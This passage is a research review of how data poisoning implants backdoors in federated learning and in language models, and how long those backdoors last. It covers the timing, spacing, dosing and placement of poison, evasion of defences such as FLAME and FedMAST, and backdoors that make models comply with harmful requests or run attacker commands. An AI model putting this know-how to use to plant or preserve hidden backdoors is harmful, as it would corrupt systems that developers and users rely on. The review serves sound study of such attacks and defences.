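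Neurotoxin slightly modifies the ordinary attack. Most of the change in an average honest update falls on a small share of the parameters. The attacker identifies these from the previous round's update and avoids changing them, putting the backdoor in parameters that later honest updates rarely change much. The table gives the backdoors' lifespans in rounds for the three sets of triggers.

| Attacked rounds | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
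|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11, 17, 18 | 67, 70, 54 |
| 60 | 18, 25, 63 | 110, 105, 147 |
| 80 | 44, 78, 124 | 197, 123, 235 |
| 100 | 55, 108, 159 | 235, 173, 173 |

The ordinary backdoor lasted five to nine times as long when the attack covered 2.5 times as many rounds. Its success rate had already reached 100% after 40 rounds, so the extra rounds must have strengthened the backdoor in a way that could not be seen in the success rate during the attack. The results have no error bars, and Neurotoxin's drop from 235 to 173 on the third set suggests that individual lifespans are rather noisy.

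Neurotoxin's advantage fits the earlier discussion of flat directions. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on poisoned examples. The highest curvature was 899 after the ordinary attack and 210 after Neurotoxin, so the same later change to the parameters would typically weaken the Neurotoxin backdoor less.

### Spacing a fixed number of attacks

Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack in which the malicious device took part in every other round for 80 rounds, sending about as many malicious updates as it would in 40 consecutive rounds. The backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 to 11 rounds for the ordinary attack and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin. The concentrated schedule therefore did better in a comparison that was close to dose-matched, unlike the iris experiment. They attribute the difference to the clean rounds in between, which partly erase the backdoor while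 the attacker is still building it. They made only one comparison for each attack, on one set of triggers.

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) varied the interval more widely. In their distributed backdoor attack, four malicious participants each train on a different piece of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. Each round had ten participants. In the multi-shot version, all four attackers submitted unscaled updates in every round. In the single-shot version, each attacker submitted one update, scaled by 100.

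The single-shot version can be used to test the effect of spacing, because the number of malicious updates stays at four whatever the interval between them. Xie and colleagues tried intervals from 0 to 50 rounds.

- With all four updates in the same round, the attack did poorly. Each was large enough to replace the model by itself, so together they moved it much too far and ruined its accuracy on the main task.
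- On MNIST and a dataset of loans, a moderate interval worked best. When the interval was too long, the model could forget the first pieces before the last one arrived.
- On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger image dataset, changing the interval from 1 to 50 rounds made little difference.

The failure at interval 0 comes more from scaling than from timing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this by dividing one update among all the attackers in a round. Xie and colleagues also found that scaling can be very conspicuous. With a scaling factor of 110, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to 2.75% in the attacked round.

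The best-known result from *DBA* compares a distributed attack, which splits the trigger among several attackers, with an attack by a single attacker who uses the whole trigger. On MNIST, the distributed backdoor still succeeded 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for the single attacker. Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to splitting the trigger. However, the distributed attackers acted in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker acted only in round 18.

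Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, used 875 training runs to separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers. Adding attackers who all used the full trigger raised the success rate in every configuration they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. In a setting like that of Xie and colleagues, one attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. The original advantage therefore seems to come mostly from making four injections instead of one.

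*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on surveillance video, suggests the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result on spacing. Four participants trained a detector of crimes and accidents, and all four took part in each of the 1,000 rounds. From round 50, one of them taught the model to treat incidents in low light as normal, either continuously or intermittently. The table gives the results for ordinary averaging.

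| | Intermittent | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Mean peak success rate | 56.7% | 77.1% |
| Mean fall in clean accuracy | 1.66% | 7.51% |
| Rounds until success settled below 25% | 250 | 53 |

The first two rows are as expected from a smaller dose. Clean accuracy normally fluctuated by 2 to 3%, so an operator could easily miss the intermittent attack. The last row, from the setting that confined the attack to the fewest parameters, is more surprising because in the one-parameter model a stronger backdoor always takes longer to fade below a given level.

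Kaur and colleagues conclude that gradual injection makes a backdoor more resistant to dilution. However, the continuous attack may have damaged clean accuracy so much that honest participants made larger corrections afterwards, which also removed the backdoor. The two schedules also delivered different amounts of poison. The 25% threshold is hard to interpret as well, because even a clean detector presumably misses some incidents in the dark.

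### Early or late in training

Backdoor attacks generally work better later in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors injected in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those injected after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early honest updates are large and reflect patterns that all participants share, so they overwrite the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect each participant's peculiarities and largely cancel out.

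The opposite seems to hold for availability attacks. *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the finding that damage early in training can be permanent, as Achille and colleagues saw with blurred images. The attacker tracks changes in the size of the gradients to detect this early critical period. The attacker uses twice the usual number of malicious participants during the period and half the usual number afterwards. If the period takes up less than a third of training, the average number is lower than in a constant attack. Yan and colleagues report that this schedule reduced accuracy by up to 6.85 times as much as the same attack with a constant number of malicious participants.

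### Durability against current defences

Recent backdoors can last much longer than the early ones, although comparable figures are scarce. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 do not report any period of clean training after the attack, so they do not show whether the backdoor lasts once the poisoning stops. Among the studies that do, FCBA uses 14 attackers, each with a different combination of trigger pieces. After 120 clean rounds, it kept a success rate of 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on a dataset of traffic signs. Another attack, SATA, kept 86.7% after 100 rounds, but that was the best of three runs.

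These figures depend on how often the attackers take part. Xie and colleagues forced all their attackers into every round of the multi-shot test, which a real server would not do. The distributed attack performed worse in *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that mainly selects participants at random. Lian and colleagues note that *BackFed* attributes this to the attackers no longer all taking part in the same rounds.

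Some backdoors persist even when the server uses a defence throughout. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested this with FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates, clips the rest and adds noise. Malicious participants took part in the first 400 rounds on CIFAR-10 and then left. The success rates of a BadNets-style attack and Neurotoxin declined gradually, while the success rate of a new attack that keeps adjusting its trigger during training stayed high.

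*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven popular defences on the same dataset against attackers who knew which defence the server used and adapted to it. Most of the defences failed against one or two malicious participants out of 20. An attacker with less information would probably find the defences harder to defeat.

Removing a backdoor after training is also unreliable. Lian and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. When the attackers split their trigger across the corners of the image, the backdoor kept 23 points more of its success rate than one with an unsplit trigger.

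Detecting malicious updates in each round can be more effective, but the few that a detector misses can still act as an intermittent attack. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that its detector, FedMAST, caught at least some malicious updates in every attacked round of the distributed backdoor attack. Against another attack, LGA, which used three malicious participants per round, it caught 92.27% of malicious updates. The remaining 7.73% amount to about one update every four rounds. Whether that is enough to maintain a backdoor depends on how quickly clean updates erase it and how the server combines the updates that remain. FedMAST can combine them using the median instead of the average.

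## Language model pretraining: the number and spacing of poisoned batches

Someone who poisons the pretraining of a language model has much less control over timing than a participant in federated learning. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text that comes largely from the web. An attacker can publish documents there, but the developer collects and shuffles them before training. The attacker chooses how many poisoned documents to publish, and the amount of other text determines how far apart they are during training.

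### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing power well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

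The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They then had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

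With 250 or 500 documents, models of every size passed that mark easily, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

The table shows what 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, amount to at each size. The last column is the number of training tokens divided by 250.

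| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The experiment therefore varied the spacing of the poisoned documents as well as their share of the data. The average gap between them grew about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. Random placement makes the gaps uneven, and in the largest dataset the longest gap would typically be about 6 billion tokens, half the standard amount of training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The similar counts suggest that the backdoor lies mostly in directions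 where the loss is fairly flat, unless something else made up for the longer gaps.

Model size could have had an effect, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied model size while keeping the amount of data constant. Their backdoor made an AI agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and gave each finished agent 32 attempts per prompt. With the more effective of two types of trigger, at least one attempt succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

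The near-constant count could thus result from two effects that roughly cancel, where extra clean text weakens each poisoned document and a larger model learns more from it. The runs with half, standard and double amounts of data avoid this problem because the model stays the same size. Success hardly varied between them, but they cover only a fourfold range of data.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, allowed Souly and colleagues to test a wider range on a single model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. It passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For a dataset of n examples, β of them poisoned, they fitted the formula:

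success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data. Still, the result makes it less likely that model size alone explains the near-constant count in pretraining.

### Poison at every step, every second step or every fifth

Souly and colleagues varied the spacing directly using Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and exact training procedure. They resumed training from the halfway point, after 71,000 steps, and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In each poisoned example, they put the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

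They trained for 100 steps with a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth, and made 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch poisoned. A batch held 1,024 examples, so the nine schedules delivered roughly these numbers of poisoned examples:

| Poisoned batches | 10% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10,240 | 25,600 | 51,200 |
| Every second step | 5,120 | 12,800 | 25,600 |
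| Every fifth step | 2,048 | 5,120 | 10,240 |

When they plotted success against training steps, wider spacing appeared to delay the backdoor. When they plotted it against the number of poisoned examples seen, the curves for the three spacings nearly coincided. The difference is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the backdoor needs K poisoned examples, each poisoned batch contains d of them, and a poisoned batch arrives every p steps. The backdoor then appears after:

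p × K/d steps

If an attack requires K = 1,000 poisoned examples and each poisoned batch contains d = 100, the model must train on ten poisoned batches. It reaches the tenth at step 10 if every batch is poisoned, step 20 if every second batch is, and step 50 if every fifth batch is. When batches are poisoned half as often, the attack takes twice as many steps but still requires 1,000 poisoned examples.

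In another set of runs, Souly and colleagues trained for 300 steps with overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples. Again, the attack was about equally successful after the same number of poisoned examples, even when the poisoning rates were very different.

These spacings are very short, however. In the one-parameter model with ηλ = 0.01, ten poisoned steps shift the parameter by about 8.1ηg when they occur every fifth step and 9.6ηg when they are consecutive. Such a small difference would be easy to miss between noisy training curves, so an effect that fades within a hundred steps could go almost unnoticed in the Pythia runs.

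The effects of neighbouring batches may also overlap. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted chosen batches of clean text into the pretraining of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's loss on such a batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it, a delay they suspect is due to momentum in the optimiser. If Pythia behaves similarly, a poisoned batch is still taking effect when the next one arrives five steps later.

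The full pretraining runs had much longer gaps between poisoned batches. With batches of 4 million tokens, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model would be trained on a poisoned document about once every 260 steps. But Souly and colleagues did not compare different spacings with the same model and dataset in these runs, so they did not test whether 250 documents in quick succession work as well as 250 spread over the whole of pretraining.

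### Denser batches and the number of gradient steps

The density of the poisoned batches, meaning the share of examples in each that were poisoned, did make a difference. At 50% density, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor than at 10%, but slightly fewer training steps.

The one-parameter model does not predict this. With plain gradient descent, doubling the poisoned share of a batch doubles the poison's contribution to the average gradient, so a given number of poisoned examples should have the same total effect however an attacker groups them. In a real network, a poisoned example's gradient also depends on what the model has already learned. All the gradients in a batch are computed from the same parameters, so 500 similar examples in one batch mostly repeat the same correction. If they are split into five batches of 100, the model changes after each batch, and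 the next gradients are based on the error that remains.

The optimiser probably adds to the effect. Pythia is trained with Adam, which rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, so doubling a gradient does not necessarily double the update.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, though they did not test this separately. The hypothesis fits their finding that a fivefold increase in density saved only a few steps, which suggests that the number of poisoned steps mattered more in these runs than the number of examples.

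The strength of each poisoned step must matter too. In another test on Pythia, four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough for a high success rate, whereas 100 poisoned documents, and so about 100 poisoned steps, were not enough in the full pretraining runs. The models and behaviours differ, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned steps.

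In a realistic attack on pretraining, the number of poisoned examples is almost the same as the number of training steps that include one. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random among 65,000 batches, usually at most one batch contains two of them. The distinction would matter to an attacker who could put many poisoned examples in one batch, like the attacker in the reordering experiments by Shumailov and colleagues. Researchers could test the hypothesis by delivering the same 1,000 poisoned examples in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 batches and comparing the results at the same learning rate.

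### Repeating the same poison over several epochs

In the full pretraining runs, each model saw each poisoned document once. Fifty documents seen in each of five epochs would give as many poisoned exposures as 250 seen once, but may not have the same effect, because a model that sees the same few documents repeatedly can memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger elsewhere.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of repetition in *PoisonBench*. They poisoned the preference data that teach a language model which of two answers people prefer. After a trigger question, the poisoned data favoured answers that mentioned a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump. With 3% of the data poisoned, or roughly 4,800 pairs of answers, one epoch had almost no effect on the 2024 model Yi-1.5-9b. The trigger raised the frequency of "Tesla" by 0.4 percentage points and that of "Trump"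 by 1.8.

Fu and colleagues then trained the same model for up to five epochs. The attack generally grew stronger with more epochs, but unevenly, and the increase in either name's frequency stayed below 10%. The model, Yi-1.5-9b, was the most resistant to this attack of the 22 they tested, so a more vulnerable model might have responded differently to repetition. They did not compare five epochs of the same poison with one epoch of five times as much new poison.

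Repetition can weaken a backdoor. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports tests of models that describe code in words, trained for one to ten epochs. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the training set contained only five poisoned examples. In two of the models, CodeT5 and PLBART, the backdoor's average success rate was below 0.01% in the first three epochs and much higher later. In a third, CodeT5+, the success rate with one type of trigger exceeded 90% at epoch 4, after 20 poisoned exposures, but fell to about 25% by epoch 10, after 50. The paper gives overfitting as the likely explanation: the model memorised the five examples and no longer recognised the trigger in new code.

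Repetition clearly increases memorisation, but the size of the effect varies widely. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted artificial strings in pretraining data to measure how much private information a model might leak. When the strings were made of rare tokens, including 16 copies instead of one only doubled the measured risk. They also added test questions with their answers. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In both cases they tested the model on the same text they had repeated, whereas a backdoor has to work on inputs the model has never seen.

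None of these experiments compares repeated poison with new poison at the same number of exposures. Researchers could make this comparison with 250 documents seen once, 50 seen five times and 25 seen ten times, spread over the same training steps. If the overfitting explanation is right, the 25 documents should produce the weakest backdoor.

### Replications and exceptions

Bordt and Pawelczyk also replicated earlier poisoning experiments in a single training run that combined ten studies. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and successfully planted two backdoors with separate triggers. One made the model repeat the user's prompt and took up 0.1% of the data, while the other made it write gibberish and took up 0.01%. Even the smaller share is about 21 million tokens, 50 times as many as in the 250 documents, so the experiment does not test whether a few hundred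 documents are enough. They also distributed the poison evenly and did not compare schedules.

Another of the ten studies used a method that could help with such a comparison. Every 1,000 steps, a control program measured how well the model had learned certain invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later training data. The same program could measure how often poisoned data must appear to keep a backdoor at a given strength.

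Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to add a hidden action to its normal work. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Souly and colleagues used three seeds per setting, so they could have missed occasional failures at 250 documents or successes at 100.

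Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens that included 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. They used the less effective type of trigger. The finished agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 20 times as much poison the rate was 0.8%, and with 200 times as much it was 20%. They did only one run at each of the two lowest doses, so the difference between 1.4% and 0.8% is probably noise. The agents also went through several stages of clean training after pretraining, so the low rates do not show how much of the behaviour they originally learned.

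Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to a rule based only on the count in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried statistical traces of the model that wrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, with or without clean lists written for other users, and asked it ordinary questions.

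| Fine-tuning data | Answers in German when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, for about 21 times as many steps | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

Adding clean data had a substantial effect, while repeating the poison about 210 times instead of ten, or adding new poison, had little. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every list comes with the name Michael, the German tendency could depend on either the name or the task of continuing lists, and training tends to link it to the task. Adding clean lists without the name links it to the name instead. This worked only when the clean data resembled the poison, and unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

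This is consistent with the pretraining results, because a web corpus always contains plenty of clean text. Those ordinary documents may have supplied the contrast needed for the gibberish backdoor. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a related experiment with old-fashioned bird names, Clarke and colleagues kept the total number of examples and steps the same. The model adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael with 600 poisoned examples, compared with 7.7% with 100.

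Availability attacks follow a different pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the pretraining data and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. With ε for the poisoning rate, the increase was roughly:

C × ε^a

In the one-parameter model, where the extra loss depends on the square of the shift, a is 2 for small poisoning rates. Halder and colleagues prove that a is normally also 2 when the loss is smooth around an ordinary minimum. In their experiments, the exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so the simple model is wrong about the exact rate. But for general damage, the share of poison is still the natural measure, so an attacker would need to add more poison as the corpus grew.

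The figure of 250 also refers to documents that reach the model, which may be far fewer than the attacker publishes. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work ignored how developers filter and process web data. Its method, HALFLIFE, estimates how much planted text gets through. If one document in ten got through, an attacker would have to publish 2,500. Posting many copies of one document might not help, because developers commonly remove duplicates before training.

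## Language models: poisoning early or late, and what later training removes

When a language model trains on a poisoned document early in a run, most of the clean data comes later and may undo the effect. Little clean data follows a document seen late in the run, but developers have usually lowered the learning rate by then, so each document changes the model less. An attacker who supplies the data for a single stage of training, such as fine-tuning, may have more choice over whether the model sees the poison early or late than one who publishes text on the web.

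### Three points in one pretraining run

Souly and colleagues took three copies of Pythia 6.9B, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in its training run. They trained each copy on ten batches of only poisoned examples, which taught the same switch from English to German as in their spacing experiment. They trained all three at the low learning rate that the original run had reached by batch 142,000, so that the copies differed only in how much clean text they had already seen.

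Each copy reached a high success rate after about four batches. The last copy had seen four times as much clean text as the first and learned the backdoor just as quickly. When each copy used the original learning rate for its point in the run, the number of batches was roughly the same, although the results were noisier at step 35,000, where the learning rate was higher.

This test is coarse because a batch holds 1,024 examples, so a difference of a few hundred examples between the copies would hardly show. It also measures success immediately after the poisoning, so it indicates how easily a model learns a backdoor at each point, but not how much of the backdoor would remain at the end of the run. The copy from step 35,000 would have had 108,000 more clean batches to train on.

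### How a backdoor fades during clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues did follow the backdoor in the last copy to the end of the run. After five poisoned batches, the model trained on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 to 100 clean steps lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000.

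A shift in the one-parameter model fades exponentially instead, because each clean step removes the same fraction of what is left. But a real network has many directions with very different curvatures. Suppose a backdoor's shift is spread over directions whose half-lives range evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one step to a million. About 82% of the total shift then remains after 10 clean steps, 65% after 100 and 48% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in clean training removes about 17 points, because it erases the shift along the next group of directions. Small recurrent networks have a wide, smooth range of curvatures, which makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it on a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate also need not fall in proportion to the shift.

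In another set of runs, Souly and colleagues started from the copy at step 71,000 and poisoned it in three ways, with different spacings and densities, until the success rate was close to 100%. They then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All three backdoors weakened slowly, but at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three runs, they draw no conclusion about which kind of schedule lasts longest, and they suggest that persistence may not be a single quantity.

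Shifts spread over several directions can easily cross in this way, but two shifts in the same direction cannot, because the larger one stays larger. For example, one backdoor might have half its shift in a direction with a half-life of 100 steps and half in a direction with a half-life of 100,000, while another has all of its shift in a direction with a half-life of 1,500. After 500 clean steps, 51% of the first shift and 79% of the second remain. After 3,000 steps, 49% and 25% remain. A short test of persistence can therefore rank two poisoning schedules in the wrong order.

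Even 3,000 steps are only about 4% of the 72,000 steps left in the original run at that point. If the decline stayed logarithmic, the other 69,000 steps would remove about 40% as many points as the first 3,000 did, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

Experiments on memorisation cover more of a pretraining run. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built to study memorisation, includes runs in which test passages appeared only during part of pretraining. Models trained on the passages early had memorised them less well by the end than models trained on them late. Within a run, memorisation increased while the passages kept appearing, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. Backdoors may fade at a different rate, because these passages were repeated many times (256 times in the forgetting tests) and a backdoor has to work on new inputs.

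*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models deliberately trained to switch output language in response to harmless triggers of three Latin words. Each poisoned sample appeared once in a run of trillions of tokens, and the triggers worked well afterwards. This is good evidence that a backdoor can survive heavy dilution, but weaker evidence about early poisoning, because samples late in the run could have maintained the backdoor.

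### Poison at the start or the end of fine-tuning

The position of the poisoned examples mattered much more when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, the dataset also had a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instructions and answers. Training lasted one epoch, with batches of 32 and a constant learning rate, and each setting was run five times.

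In one arrangement the researchers shuffled everything together. In the other two they mixed the poison with the refusals and put this block either before or after all the harmless data. Results were similar with datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

| Position of the poison | Outcome at the end of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | The most successful arrangement |
| At the end | About as successful with 100 or more poisoned examples, unsuccessful with 20 |
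| At the start | Mostly unsuccessful, but 20 examples could leave some effect |

In a longer test, they poisoned the model first and then trained it on clean data only. The success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, whatever the number of poisoned ones. (That is about 3,100 steps with batches of 32. The paper gives 32,000, which does not fit the stated batch size.)

Twenty poisoned examples can have more effect at the start of fine-tuning than at the end, even though later clean training removes most of what the model learns from early poison. This could happen if a model learns the backdoor less easily as fine-tuning proceeds. The original Llama model learned something from 20 poisoned examples, and the harmless data then removed much of the effect but not all of it. A model already trained on the harmless data learned almost nothing from 20 poisoned examples. With enough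 additional clean training, the remaining effect of early poisoning also disappears.

Harmless fine-tuning made the model harder to poison, and the effect grew with the amount of harmless data. Poison at the end needed more examples after about 10,000 harmless ones than after about 1,000. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the harmless data may move the model's weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

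Momentum may partly explain why late poison is weak. With 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals, the block fills little more than one batch. If the optimiser was Adam with its usual settings, each new gradient enters a running average with a weight of 10%, and the rest of its effect comes over the following steps. A gradient from the last step would then have only 10% of its eventual effect before training stopped, and one from the step before it 19%. For a block with 100 poisoned examples, which fills about six batches, the average across those batches would be about 30%. Poison at the start of training does not lose any of its effect this way. But momentum cannot explain why more harmless data beforehand makes the attack harder. Adding a few clean steps after the late poison would show how much momentum matters.

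A simpler possible explanation for the advantage of evenly spread poison is that it appears in more batches. When 10,000 examples are shuffled, 20 poisoned ones fall in about 19 different batches, compared with one or two when they form a block. If a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, an idea that came from the Pythia spacing experiment, the shuffled arrangement should do better. The difference between spread and concentrated poison would then be partly due to the number of poisoned steps.

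Clean data mixed in with the poison can also help an attack, as Clarke and colleagues found with number lists. They saw the same effect in a small image classifier trained on 500 digits that carried a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of other digits. When those other digits were given a patch, the classifier put 9.8% of them in class 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched examples of the digits they had poisoned, it put 60.5% there. From the additional examples, the classifier learned that the label 7 went with the patch and not with the digit's shape. The refusals in the Llama experiment provided a similar contrast, but they stayed next to the poison in all three arrangements, so this contrast probably does not explain why spreading worked best.

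The Llama and Pythia results still differ in two ways. First, more clean training before the poisoning made Llama harder to poison but had no visible effect on Pythia. The dose may explain this, because Pythia trained on about 4,100 poisoned examples in four batches, too many to reveal a rise in the required number from 20 to 100. Second, clean training after the poisoning removed the Llama backdoor almost completely but only somewhat weakened the Pythia backdoors over a similar number of steps. The experiments differed in dose, behaviour, learning rate and type of clean data, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

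### The learning rate when the poison arrives

The constant learning rate in the Llama experiment favoured late poison. Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a learning rate that decreased linearly over the run, which is closer to common practice. Evenly spread poison worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the end failed even in amounts that had worked at the constant rate.

In a dataset of 10,000 examples, a block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals at the end takes up the last 2% of the run. If the learning rate falls to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over that block. In a dataset of 1,000, the same block takes up the last 20%, and the average is 10%. Poison at the start gets almost the full rate, but it still mostly failed because of the clean data that followed. With a falling rate, an attacker who could choose the position would therefore do best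 to spread the poison out, as random shuffling does.

Higher constant learning rates made every poisoned example more effective. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers scale the learning rate by a multiplier. They used 1,000 examples, one per batch, with the poisoned examples for the switch to German scattered at random. The number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% fell from 90 to 20 as the multiplier rose from 1 to 16.

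The multiplier of 16 reduced the number from 90, but not to the roughly 6 expected if only the total size of the poisoned steps mattered. One reason, from the one-parameter model, is that a higher learning rate also makes the clean steps between two poisoned ones remove more of the shift. A backdoor may also need some minimum variety of examples, however large the steps are.

A low learning rate does not protect a model against a large dose of poison. The Pythia copies learned the backdoor in four batches at the lowest of the three rates. However, those batches contained only poisoned data, and an attacker who has planted 250 documents in a web corpus cannot group them together in the last few training steps.

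### Training that works against the backdoor

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into an assistant through further stages called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people prefer, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The data in these stages is also usually clean, but unlike more web text, it may teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants.

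Research from 2024 was mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that the backdoors persisted through safety training, particularly in the larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that this work added the poison after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. The backdoors therefore did not have to survive any pretraining before safety training began.

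Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned and placed at random. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat the user's prompt, and the third made it favor certain products or false claims. The gibberish attack persisted even with 0.001% of tokens poisoned.

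The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, did not make the finished models measurably less safe. Safety training directly teaches models to refuse such requests, whereas post-training rarely addresses the behaviour taught by the other three attacks. The poisoned models may also have been too weak to write a harmful answer, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

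Souly and colleagues tested whether training a model against a backdoor's behaviour removes the backdoor. German answers stood in for harmful behaviour in their experiments, so they imitated alignment training with German questions answered in English, none of which contained the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned the backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Training on about 100 of the new examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples over 250 steps reduced the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first trained on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

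Thousands of steps of ordinary text had only weakened the Pythia backdoors, so the content of the later training seems to matter more than its length. Removing a backdoor is probably harder in practice than in this test, because the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German and could write examples against exactly that. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can only hope that the usual post-training data happen to counter it. The GPT-3.5 backdoor may also have been easy to remove because fine-tuning services often adjust only a small number of added parameters, as Souly and colleagues note.

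The study did not put the models trained on 250 poisoned documents through realistic post-training. The only backdoors it tested against supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly disappeared, though later papers sometimes cite it as showing that backdoors survive them.

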